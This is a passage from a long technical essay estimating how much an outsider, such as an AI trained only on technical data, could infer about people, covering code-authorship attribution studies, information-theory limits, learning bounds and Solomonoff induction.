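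Code is also harder to attribute when the problem has one obvious solution. In one LeetCode exercise, which is to check whether a number is a power of two, most people choose the same fast method, so their programs look alike and the models often confused them. Dipongkor and colleagues use this kind of similarity to explain why average accuracy was only 64% for C++ programs but 94% for C# programs. However, 142 people had written programs in C++ and only four had written any in C#, so a model that recognised C# would have had far fewer people to choose from.

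All these figures also apply only to authors who are not trying to hide their identity. Bisztray and colleagues report that deliberate edits caused two leading classifiers, including the one from 2015, to misidentify the author in 99% of attempts.

### Predicting gender and region

If coding style could reveal traits that many people share, code would provide more information about humanity than a list of names does. Zinnat (2021) tried to predict programmers' gender and region from their C++ programs in *Classification of computer programming contest programs*. The features were lines of code, the number of independent paths through the program, and measures based on counts of operators and the values they act on. Accuracy for gender was 91.7% when the programmers had solved the same problems and 86.4% when they had solved different ones. Accuracy for region was 75.2%.

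How much information these accuracy figures imply depends on what share of the programs each group wrote. If men had written 90% of them, a classifier could be right 90% of the time by always answering "man", without using the code at all. If men and women had written equal numbers, 91.7% accuracy would imply that the code carries at least 0.59 bits of information about the programmer's gender. For two equally common regions, 75.2% accuracy would imply at least 0.19 bits about the programmer's region.

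In *Investigating the Impact of Programming Styles to Improve Code Quality*, Abdullah (2025) pointed out that earlier studies of this kind used relatively small data sets. Abdullah collected more than 700,000 C++ programs from GitHub and the contest site Codeforces, and balanced the groups by discarding programs from the larger ones, so that a model could no longer score well by always giving the same answer. Models that read the source code did better than those that used only summary measurements.

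Balancing does not remove other differences between the groups, such as experience. In the Code Jam data, people who solved more problems also tended to write longer programs. If the men and women in a sample differed in contest experience, program length would help predict gender even if gender had no effect on style. And if one woman's programs appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can get her gender right by recognising her, without learning anything about women in general.

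Inferring region from code has similar problems. People who attended the same university may have learned the same template, and comments in Russian would reveal a region through language rather than programming style. Region labels can also be very broad. One of Abdullah's is "high GDP", which groups Japan with Germany, so even a perfect classifier for it would reveal little about either culture.

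### When AI writes the code

Bisztray and colleagues tested whether language models have recognisable styles too. They wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given length, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each wrote a C program for every task. A classifier trained on most of the 32,000 programs could tell GPT-4.1's from GPT-4o's with 97.56% accuracy, although OpenAI made both. Among five models from different companies, its accuracy was 95.40%, which implies that a program carries at least 2.0 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify which of the five wrote it.

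If a person asks a model for a sorting program and uses the answer unchanged, the data processing inequality implies that the program cannot contain more information about that person than their request and choice of model did. Editing the program, or choosing between several versions, would add more. Code from people who rely on AI should therefore reveal less about them, and samples of their older work may no longer help to identify them.

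AI-written code is more likely to preserve shared human conventions than individual styles, because AI models learned to program from human code. Their programs still use English words as names and display numbers in base ten. A data set written entirely by AI might hide thousands of individual styles, but an outsider might still learn nearly as much about these conventions from it as from human code.

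Developers would also find it hard to reliably separate human code from AI code. Bisztray and colleagues describe a test in ten programming languages in which a detector's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after a different model paraphrased the programs.

### Why the labels matter

All the classifiers described so far had labelled samples as reference data. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "inoperable if samples are not available".

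In the 2015 study, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested programs whose authors were not in the training samples. They trained a random forest on code by 30 programmers and gave it 420 programs by 30 other people. It attributed every program to one of the original 30, but never with more than 14.7% of its trees in agreement. By requiring at least 15% agreement, the researchers could reject all 420 attributions and conclude that someone outside the original 30 wrote each program, but they could not identify that person.

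Let A be the author's name, C the program and S the labelled samples. The experiments measure I(A;C|S), the information the program gives about the name to a reader who has the samples. For a reader who has only a list of names, I(A;C) is zero, just as the decimal comma gave no information to a reasoner who didn't know which languages use it.

Better models need fewer code samples to identify an author. Bisztray and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 matched 65–69% of programs to the right author, given more than 500 candidates and one labelled sample from each. GPT-4's training on an enormous amount of human code and text presumably helped it judge which similarities matter, but it still needed the one sample to connect a style with a person.

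A reader could sort programs into groups without knowing who wrote them. Watson recounts that Paul Oman and Curtis Cook did this in 1988. They recorded whether each program contained certain typographic patterns and grouped the programs by similarity, using the authors' names only to check the result. The groups matched the authors surprisingly well.

In principle, sorting could recover most of the bits. The 1,600 contestants wrote nine programs each, or 14,400 in total. Specifying who wrote each one takes

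log₂ (14,400! / (9!)¹⁶⁰⁰) ≈ 149,000 bits.

Once the programs are grouped by author, matching the 1,600 groups to 1,600 names takes log₂ 1,600!, or about 15,000 bits. The other 134,000 bits only specify which programs share an author. An ideal inferrer might recover many of those bits from the programs alone, but they would reveal very little about what the authors are like.

An outsider who found these groups could reasonably infer that the code had many makers, each with consistent habits, which is a modest fact about humanity. But programs by different AI models also form recognisable groups, so the outsider might not be able to tell whether a group came from a person, a team with strict rules or an AI model.

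The habits that identify a programmer are weak evidence of character. When Dipongkor and colleagues examined what their models relied on, one author stood out for frequent use of "int", which declares a whole number, and another for comments that begin with two slashes. An outsider could measure such habits very precisely, but would need information about the people as well as their code to learn whether those who write many comments are also patient, or had strict teachers.

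## What is the least evidence that any method of inference needs?

Information theory limits how far an outsider who lacks labels can make up for them by thinking harder. Some of these limits hold for every possible method.

### Why computation adds no evidence

Let H be some facts about people, D the data, and C whatever a reasoner concludes from the data. The data processing inequality is

I(H;C) ≤ I(H;D).

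This follows from writing the total information that D and C provide about H in two ways. Counting D first gives I(H;D) + I(H;C|D) bits. The second term is zero, because C depends only on D and perhaps on coin tosses unrelated to people. Counting C first gives I(H;C) + I(H;D|C) for the same total. Since I(H;D|C) cannot be negative, I(H;C) is at most I(H;D).

A program can replace every decimal comma with a 1 and every decimal point with a 0 without losing any information about which mark was used, but replacing both with a 1 loses all of that information. No program can keep more of it than the first replacement does, however long it runs.

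The inequality concerns averages, so it allows lucky guesses. A program that ignores its input and always prints "Turkish" will sometimes be right, though its output has no mutual information with the programmer's language. Could a program also print a whole Turkish dictionary that its data did not contain?

The mathematician Leonid Levin answered this with a version for single objects. For two files x and y, the mutual information is

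I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

which is the number of bits that one program saves by producing both files together. Let x be the training data, y the Turkish dictionary, and z the output of a program q that runs on x. As Grünwald and Vitányi show, I(z:y) is at most I(x:y) + K(q), plus a small constant. The term K(q) is there because a program can print a Turkish dictionary from any input if the dictionary is inside the program. A 600-line training program can therefore add at most about 200,000 bits about Turkish, and only if its author put them there.

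Randomness hardly helps, because the probability that random choices add d bits of information about y is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵈ. For 100 bits, enough for about ten Turkish word forms, that is a constant times about 10⁻³⁰. Levin stated these laws in 1974 without proofs. Vereshchagin (2019) supplied the missing proof of the randomised law for infinite sequences in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*.

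These laws cover programs that eventually halt, but no such program can carry out Solomonoff induction. A program can only approximate it more and more closely, with no way to compute how close it is. *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms* (2013) extends Levin's result to computations of this kind and finds that it fails only for "exotic" inputs, which contain a great deal of information about which programs halt. Source code and physical measurements are presumably not exotic, so even an ideal inferrer must get its information about people from the data or its prior.

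### Why a terabyte may still be too little

A file of n bits can have 2ⁿ different contents, so any fixed method can draw at most 2ⁿ different conclusions from it. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for an adult's English, 12.5 million bits, corresponds to 2¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities. The chance of identifying exactly the right one from n bits of data is at most

2ⁿ⁻¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The chance of inferring the right answer is 1 in 1,024 if the data is ten bits short, and practically zero if it is a thousand bits short. Less than about 1.5 megabytes of compressed data therefore cannot determine the language exactly. With the corrected formula, the minimum is about three megabytes, and an outsider without a human mind would need more.

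A terabyte of code easily meets the counting bound. It holds eight trillion bits, 640,000 times the estimate for English, and would still hold 64,000 times the estimate if it compressed to a tenth of its size. But the bound counts every bit, whether or not it carries information about English. The data processing inequality implies that only the bits that depend on English can help, and that repeating them adds no information.

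Ordinary code probably has enough English in its comments, though these cover far fewer subjects than conversation does. Stripped code would need 142,000 separate clues about the English language, each as large as the 88-bit keyboard layout, to reach 12.5 million bits. Nobody has counted the clues in a terabyte of stripped code, but most of the known ones concern units, bodies and conventions for numbers.

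### The cost of learning from examples

The counting bound applies to the best possible evidence, in which every bit is useful. Real learners often must work from examples they did not choose. In the classical theory of this problem, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes errors on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

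The least evidence a method needs depends on how flexible the possible rules are. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases for which the rules allow every combination of answers. For rules of the form "answer yes above some cutoff", it is 1. A single number can get either answer, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

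Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives a lower bound that other researchers proved in 1989. If the VC dimension is d, the learner needs at least

(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples, provided that ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Hanneke then proved that a certain method, which takes a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data, needs only a constant factor more than the known lower bounds.

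Suppose an outsider wants to learn which of 40,000 English words name living things, and any combination of answers is possible at the start. The VC dimension is then 40,000. To get at most 1% wrong with 99% confidence, the outsider needs at least 39,999 / 0.32, or about 125,000, labelled examples.

The bound requires 125,000 examples for 40,000 words because the learner must succeed however often each word appears, even if the frequencies make learning difficult. A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses such a case. With ε at 1%, a single word makes up 96% of the examples, and the other 39,999 share the remaining 4%, so each appears about once in a million draws. Guessing on all the rare words would produce a 2% error rate. To halve that, the learner must see half of the rare words, which takes about 693,000 draws.

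This worst-case assumption does not fit technical data, because nobody arranges the world to defeat a learner. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a learning problem whose sample complexity is exponential in the usual theory but only polynomial if a reasonably small computer circuit can generate the examples. The answer is always no except on a huge set of cases that no such circuit can sample widely. A learner can therefore memorise the few cases from the set that keep appearing and answer no to everything else. Blanc and colleagues conclude that VC bounds "can be overly pessimistic". Their problem is artificial, so it does not prove that languages are easy to learn, but it shows that a large VC dimension alone does not prove that they are hard to learn.

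The example also ignores regularities among words. Someone who knows that "teacher" names a living thing can guess the same about "baker" and "painter", so most of the 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of answers are very unlikely.

The theory also assumes that examples are independent random draws. Programmers copy code from one another and reuse their own, so a second project may add little to the first, and a learner needs more examples. Carefully chosen examples can reduce the number needed. A textbook author can show where a cutoff lies with two examples, one just above it and one just below. But choosing examples doesn't always remove the dependence on VC dimension. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies Leslie Valiant's original model, in which the learner can also ask questions, and proves that the learner needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions in total.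 For the 40,000 words, that is about 4,444.

So 125,000 is not a minimum for a system trained on technical data. However, every example in the theory comes with the correct label, which makes learning easier, whereas stripped code has no labels about living things.

### What an approximate picture costs

Someone can understand people without having every word of their language. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, calculates the fewest bits (the rate) needed to keep a measure of error (the distortion) within an acceptable limit.

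Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. With no information about a person, the best guess is the average, and the typical error is 7 centimetres. One bit can specify whether the person is taller or shorter than average. The best guess is then 5.6 centimetres above or below the average, and the typical error falls to 4.2 centimetres. A code that describes many people's heights together can reduce the error to 3.5 centimetres with the same one bit per person, and each further bit per person halves the error. Perfect accuracy would take infinitely many bits, but no practical use requires it.

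For yes-or-no facts, if the two answers are equally common and a share D of errors is acceptable, the minimum is

R(D) = 1 − h(D)

bits per fact, where h is the same function as in Fano's inequality. Recording 40,000 such facts exactly takes 40,000 bits. If 10% can be wrong, one method is to record 80% of the answers and guess the rest, which takes 32,000 bits. The best possible code takes only about 21,000, because it spreads the errors more cleverly.

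The estimate for English shrinks even more. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess amounts to 312 bits per word, of which 300 are for meaning. An outsider who learned only the 3,000 most common words, plus all the phonemes and syntax, would need about 940,000 bits, or 7.5% of the full estimate. Allowing 41% more uncertainty along each of the 300 dimensions of a word's meaning would save half a bit per dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 490,000 bits, or 61 kilobytes.

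How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. A dictionary that confuses "crimson" with "scarlet" is useful for most purposes, but one that swaps "yes" and "no" is dangerous, even though both have only two wrong entries. Grünwald and Vitányi make a similar point about measurements, where the leading digits usually matter most but a count of missing bits would treat all digits alike.

These minimums also assume that someone who knows the truth has chosen the most useful bits to send, but nobody chose the contents of a physics table to describe people. Technical data must contain at least 490,000 bits about English to support even the rough picture described above, and even more than that may not be enough, because the bits may be about the wrong things. For example, nobody could learn the 3,000 most common words from a million bits about how English speakers abbreviate variable names.

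### When does structure reveal meaning?

An outsider can often discover how a file is organised without being told. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this on the message that astronomers sent into space from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. The message is a picture of 1,679 black or white pixels, sent as a single row. The receiver has to work out that the row should be cut into lines of 23 pixels.

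Zenil and colleagues tried many widths and estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each picture. For each estimate, they cut the picture into blocks of four by four pixels and looked up how readily very small programs produce each block. At most widths the picture looked like noise, but at a width of 23 the estimated complexity dropped sharply. The drop was still visible after they replaced 3% of the pixels with random ones, but not when they replaced more. Enlarging every pixel to a block of six by six made the method much more resistant to noise. In a test on 102 photographs of varied subjects, the correct dimensions had the lowest estimated complexity about 80% of the time.

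The method assumes that the message is compressible and that the sender is not trying to deceive. It also recovers very little information. Picking one width out of 1,679 gives at most 10.7 bits, and since 1,679 is 23 times 73, a receiver who expects a complete rectangle has only two serious candidates, 23 and 73. The picture includes a human figure and a sketch of DNA, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a receiver without human context could hardly recognise them.

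In *contest an alien message*, a puzzle on the internet forum LessWrong, the author posted a file without explanation and asked readers to find the process that had produced it. An ordinary compression program reduced the file only to 59% of its size. But readers noticed that the file made sense as a list of 2,095 numbers in the standard format computers use for decimals, and that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones. Within two days, one reader had written a program of fewer than 20 lines that reproduced the whole file. The program starts from three numbers and repeatedly adds new ones by halving, multiplying and subtracting earlier ones.

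This is impressive, but the readers already knew the number format, and the file contained the complete output of a simple rule. One participant was disappointed by the "trivial encoding". In an earlier debate, they had offered a harder example, a megabyte of telemetry (sensor readings from a machine). Suppose that every 20 bytes, the file contains a four-byte value that differs only slightly from the one before. A compression program can use this pattern to make the file much smaller. But the value might still be a whole number, a decimal, or two readings from a pair of sensors. If it is a temperature, it may be stored as a raw voltage count that can't be interpreted without the calibration table for that type of sensor.

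Others replied that the right interpretation usually looks more orderly than the wrong ones. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so a program can find the image's width by looking for the smoothest picture. The sceptic objected that there are too many formats to try and that a picture and its mirror image are equally smooth. Unlimited computing power removes only the first objection, because data that are equally likely under two interpretations provide no evidence for one over the other.

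An outsider can sometimes use physics to work out what a value measures. Suppose the telemetry also includes the pressure of a sealed gas. If the outsider plotted pressure against the mystery value and found a straight line, they could infer that the value is probably a temperature. If the line reached zero pressure at −273, they would also know where absolute zero lies on the scale. The outsider's knowledge of physics supplies the reference data here. The same approach would not work for a column of numbers that recorded how much people trusted their neighbours.

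Goldwasser and colleagues made this idea of shared ground precise in their theory of translation without parallel texts. Their translator needs a prior that rates how plausible any sentence in the target language is. It compares many possible ways of translating the unknown language and picks the one whose results are most plausible overall.

In one model, both languages describe networks of facts, such as which animal eats which. If a Welsh text contains "bwytaodd siarc siarc" and an English one contains "sharks eat sharks", the repeated word suggests that "siarc" means shark. Other words follow from what sharks eat. Suppose the reader knows n concepts, r of which appear in the unknown language, with an average of d facts about each concept. Let α measure how well the two networks agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. After m sentences, the error rate is at most a constant times

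log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More sentences shrink only the second term. The first remains because parts of a network can look alike. For example, two groups of three animals can have the same pattern of who eats whom. More facts about each concept reduce this ambiguity, but if agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the reader needs 100 times as many facts per concept to keep the first term the same. Goldwasser and colleagues' experiments with this model used at most ten concepts.

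Their other model assumes no grammar and relies on "common nonsense", meaning texts that are implausible in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible text into nonsense. The number of texts required grows with the number of bits needed to specify the translator, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable in general.

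The constants in this model are explicit, so we can apply it to English. Matching 40,000 words to 40,000 ready-made concepts takes about 554,000 bits. If a tenth of all texts are nonsense in both languages and the language has at least 3.7 billion possible texts, about 230 million random texts are enough to reduce the error rate to 10%. GitHub has more distinct comments than that, about 300 million, but they are not random samples of English, and an outsider trained on physics would not have all 40,000 concepts.

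The assumptions about the prior are even harder to meet. It must rate every correct translation as plausible and enough nonsensical ones as implausible. Goldwasser and colleagues report that the language model GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". That difference amounts to about ten bits, and GPT-3 learned it from texts by people who knew about cows. An outsider who knew only physics could reject a story in which someone was in two places at once, but not one in which someone thanked a stranger for an insult.

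A fluent result would not prove that the translation was right either. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. An outsider who mistranslated a physics manual would probably find out when the predictions failed, but they could not use the manual to discover that they had mixed up the words for pride and shame.

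## How much evidence does Solomonoff induction need?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the formal version of an ideal inferrer. Researchers have proved upper bounds on its prediction errors. These bounds show how much evidence is enough, whereas the counting bound shows how much is necessary.

### Programs, weights and deletions

Solomonoff induction treats any data as a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It starts with every possible program for a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer. Each program prints a possibly endless string of digits. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As each digit of the data arrives, the method deletes the programs that print something else. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next with the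 total weight of those that print a 0.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive these weights from treating all programs equally. Short programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them out to a given length. Suppose every string of 1,000 bits is an equally likely program. A 10-bit program works the same way whatever the other 990 bits are, because the computer never reads them. So 2⁹⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings behave like that program, a share of 2⁻¹⁰.

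In symbols, the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers each such program p once, without padding. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), and researchers usually rescale the result to allow for programs that stop printing.

Suppose there were only three programs:

| Program | Length | Output | Share of weight at the start | Share after 001 | Share after 0011 |
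|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 000000… | 62% | Deleted | Deleted |
| B | 3 bits | 001001… | 31% | 80% | Deleted |
| C | 5 bits | 001111… | 8% | 20% | 100% |

C is the true source. All three programs print 0 twice, so the reasoner learns nothing from the first two digits. It then gives the third digit a 38% chance of being 1, the combined share of B and C. The digit is 1, so the reasoner deletes A. B started with four times the weight of C and still has four times as much, because both programs print the same first three digits. The reasoner therefore gives the fourth digit only a 20% chance of being 1, and is wrong a second time when the digit is 1. Only C is left after that, and every later prediction is correct.

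Many real sources involve chance. A hypothesis about such a source is a program that computes probabilities, and the reasoner multiplies the program's weight by the probability the program gave to each digit that arrives. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this version agrees with the first up to a constant factor, because a mixture of predictable programs can imitate a random source.

### A limit on the total error

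Let μ be the true source of the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At every step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability and the true probability for each of the two possible digits, square both differences and add them. Solomonoff proved that the expected total over all steps, however many there are, is at most

K(μ) ln 2,

apart from a constant. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe can cause a total squared error of about 693.

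The proof rests on a property called dominance. M combines the weighted probabilities from every source, and none of them is negative, so M(x) must be at least as large as the contribution from μ alone:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

ln (μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on the length of x. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its digits, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per digit. On average, each term is at least as large as the squared error at that step. The squared errors therefore cannot add up to more than K(μ) ln 2.

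In the toy example, the reasoner gave the four digits that arrived probabilities of 1, 1, 5/13 and 1/5. Their product is 1/13, which is C's starting share. The errors on the last two digits were 8/13 and 4/5, which add up to about 1.4. This total is below ln 13, or about 2.6, and below the 3.5 that the formula gives for a 5-bit program. The errors don't need to be squared here because the limit also holds for plain errors when the source involves no chance.

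Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, emphasises that the guarantee of good predictions comes from dominance, and doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything to it. The same proof works for any prior that gives the true source some weight w, with a limit of ln(1/w). A reasoner whose prior favoured worlds like ours would therefore need less evidence about people.

The theorem also limits how often the reasoner can be badly wrong. If its probabilities are off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the two possible digits, or 0.02 in total. The expected number of predictions off by at least 0.1 is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 / 0.02, or about 35 times K(μ).

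Even someone who knew the source exactly would make mistakes if it involved chance. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compared the two kinds of predictor when each must name a digit and picks it at random according to its probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than

H + √(2EH)

additional errors, where H is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit source on which the informed predictor makes a million errors, this comes to about 38,000 more, or less than 4%.

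None of these limits determines when the errors occur. A source could print a billion zeros and then a novel, and the reasoner would make most of its errors after the change. The method never rules out such a change. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, the probability it gives to a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)). This probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description.

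The guarantee is weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider a string in which every second digit repeats the one before it and the rest can be anything. The errors on the repeated digits shrink towards zero, but their sum can be infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but the upper bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove for it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule.

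### What earlier data are worth

A reasoner that has already read a terabyte of technical data may know a good deal about what comes next. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved that after data x of length l, the expected total of all future squared errors is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2

plus a constant. K(μ|x) is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has x.

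The paper's example is a source that shows the same picture over and over. The picture has 512 × 512 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, so if it has no pattern, describing it takes 6,291,456 bits. Solomonoff's original theorem bounds the total error at about 4.4 million. But after one showing, a very short program can describe the source as "repeat that picture", so K(μ|x) is close to zero, and the new theorem bounds all future error by a small constant.

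The amount of evidence needed also depends on its form. Chernov and colleagues describe a predictor that never sees the picture and learns only whether each guess was right. It might have to try nearly all of the 2^6,291,456 possible pictures.

The term K(l) accounts for the difficulty of predicting when a change will come. Suppose a string has l zeros followed by endless ones. Someone who has the zeros can describe the source very briefly as "switch to ones now", but the reasoner had no reason to expect a switch at that point. Chernov and colleagues prove that their theorem would fail in general without a term of this kind. K(l) is small, at most about 2 log₂ l, which is 86 bits for a terabyte.

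Suppose the reasoner finishes its terabyte of technical data and begins to receive ordinary human writing. The source μ covers both parts. The reasoner has already learned the technical part, so K(μ|x) mostly consists of the bits about people that the technical data left out. Suppose there are 100 million of these, which is in the range of the earlier estimates for English and inborn psychology combined. The limit on future error is then about 69 million, and on average the reasoner's predictions would be off by 0.1 or more for at most 3.5 billion binary digits. At eight bits per character and six characters per word, that many digits make a text of 72 million words, which happens to be within the range of what a child hears by age 18.

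If the technical data included code comments that supplied 10 million of the missing bits, the figure would fall to 65 million words. If the developers had stripped the code and it supplied only 10,000 bits about people, the figure would fall by about 7,000 words. The figure could also be higher, because human writing draws on what people remember. With a billion missing bits, it would be 720 million words. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) acknowledges that the complexity of a source relative to what the reasoner already knows "may well be high", and that this has contributed to scepticism about the method.

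These amounts are enough for an ideal inferrer, but it may need much less. A record of when people switch their lights on and off depends on only a few facts about them, so the inferrer could soon predict the record well even if a full description of its source included all of human psychology. It would probably be hard to keep a STEM AI ignorant of people after training, because a few gigabytes of ordinary text could teach an ideal inferrer much about them, however little its technical data had revealed.

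### Two worlds with the same technical data

A reasoner can predict data well without identifying what produced it. Suppose programs A and B each simulate a whole world, including its people, and then print the technical data those people collected. The two peoples speak different languages, but their stripped code and physics tables are identical. A is 20 bits shorter than B, perhaps because one accident in its world's history has a shorter description.

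Before seeing any data, the reasoner favours A by 2²⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after data x:

odds after = odds before × P(x|A) / P(x|B).

Both programs print exactly x, so x has probability 1 under each, and the odds stay at 1,048,576 to 1 whether x is one terabyte long or a thousand. If B is the real world, the reasoner will predict every digit of the technical data as well as anyone could while being almost certain of the wrong language. If the programs had the same length, it would always consider the two languages equally likely.

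This does not contradict the theorems, which only cover errors in predicting the digits that arrive. A and B agree on all of those.

A little human data would be enough to decide between A and B. One sentence that only B prints would eliminate A. If each observation is only twice as likely in world B as in world A, 20 independent observations make the odds even and 30 favour B by about 1,000 to 1.

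In reality, the reasoner would have a vast number of candidate worlds to consider and would divide its confidence among all those that fit. Whether a superintelligence could work out a great deal from a few images therefore depends partly on how many different worlds could have produced them.

### The choice of programming language

A's 20-bit advantage depends on the language the programs are written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a built-in instruction for printing ten zeros followed by ones, the second program could be shorter, in which case the reasoner would expect a one next.

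*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) poses a similar puzzle about emeralds. The evidence available at the time supported "all emeralds are green" no better than "emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue". *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) shows more generally that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, the choice of language can change the hypotheses' relative lengths arbitrarily, so some other language would make B 20 bits shorter than A.

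Defenders of the method reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. An interpreter is a program that lets one language run programs written in another. If an interpreter takes a million bits, switching languages can lengthen the shortest description of a source by at most a million bits and raise the limit on total error by at most about 693,000. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for Solomonoff induction the choice changes the bounds only by a constant. Neth grants that reasoners who use different languages will almost surely come to agree on their predictions as they see more of the same data.

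This is a good reply for predictions about physics, where the data keep arriving and bear on the question. It doesn't help with A and B, because the technical data never correct the initial preference between them. A million bits is small compared with a terabyte but enormous compared with 20 bits, so the reasoner's opinion about which language people speak would depend on its programming language.

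To make the choice of language more neutral, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest ruling out languages with built-in biases towards complicated strings. They would require each language to have a short interpreter in an agreed reference language. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference language and that choosing the most natural candidate is circular. Another idea is to average over all universal computers, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this leads back to the same class of priors, so the arbitrary choice becomes the choice of weights in the average.

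An existing programming language would also bring in some information about people. Python has a built-in routine for printing numbers in base ten, which would make worlds where people count in tens slightly simpler to describe.

### Why no computer can run it

To decide which programs to delete, the reasoner has to know what each one prints. A program that has run for a year without printing its next digit may print it tomorrow or never, and no general procedure can determine which. A real computer has to stop each program after some time limit. A longer limit can reveal more programs that fit the data, so the estimate of M(x) can only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg explains that this ratio can move in either direction, so a longer computation may make the prediction worse.

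The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable substitute for Solomonoff induction fails to predict some computable sequences. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that repeatedly computes the predictor's probabilities for the next binary digit and prints the less probable one. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, even though an ordinary program generates the whole string. Neth adds that two substitutes can fail on different sequences. Their predictions may then not converge, and the same evidence can even push them towards complete disagreement. Someone who relies on computable approximations therefore cannot assume that more data will make the choice of language unimportant.

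Ideal Solomonoff induction predicts well once the data are sufficiently longer than the program that generates them. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a practical version could do something similar if computers could efficiently estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. That is a lot to assume, since such estimates would also make it possible to break modern encryption.

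Getting close to the ideal on average may not be enough either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can have a tiny average gap from the ideal and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with K(μ). The average weights each source by its prior, so an approximation can do very badly on an improbable source with almost no effect on its average. With a gap of one billionth and a source of 50 bits, the total error can be on the order of 10⁻⁹ × 2⁵⁰, or about a million. If the source of human writing takes 100 million bits to describe, its weight is only 2^(−100,000,000), so an approximation could be useless for predicting human writing and still be almost perfect on average.

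## Could an ideal reasoner find humanity by searching simple universes?

If the laws of physics are simple, an ideal reasoner could in principle simulate every simple universe and keep those in which someone produces exactly the data it has. The remaining universes would contain the people who produced the data, along with their languages and customs. The best-known version of this idea appears in a short story about an alien message.

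### A picture in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as binary digits. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, the changes stop.

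The digits come in groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar. The sequence also roughly repeats every 16,384 digits, so people arrange it as a grid of 256 rows of 512 groups each. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may show a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. A third grid shows how the objects accelerate.

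The humans in the story stand for an AI system, and the aliens, who think far more slowly, stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, perhaps not as its leading theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a bent blade of grass might be enough to suggest the theory from the first frame.

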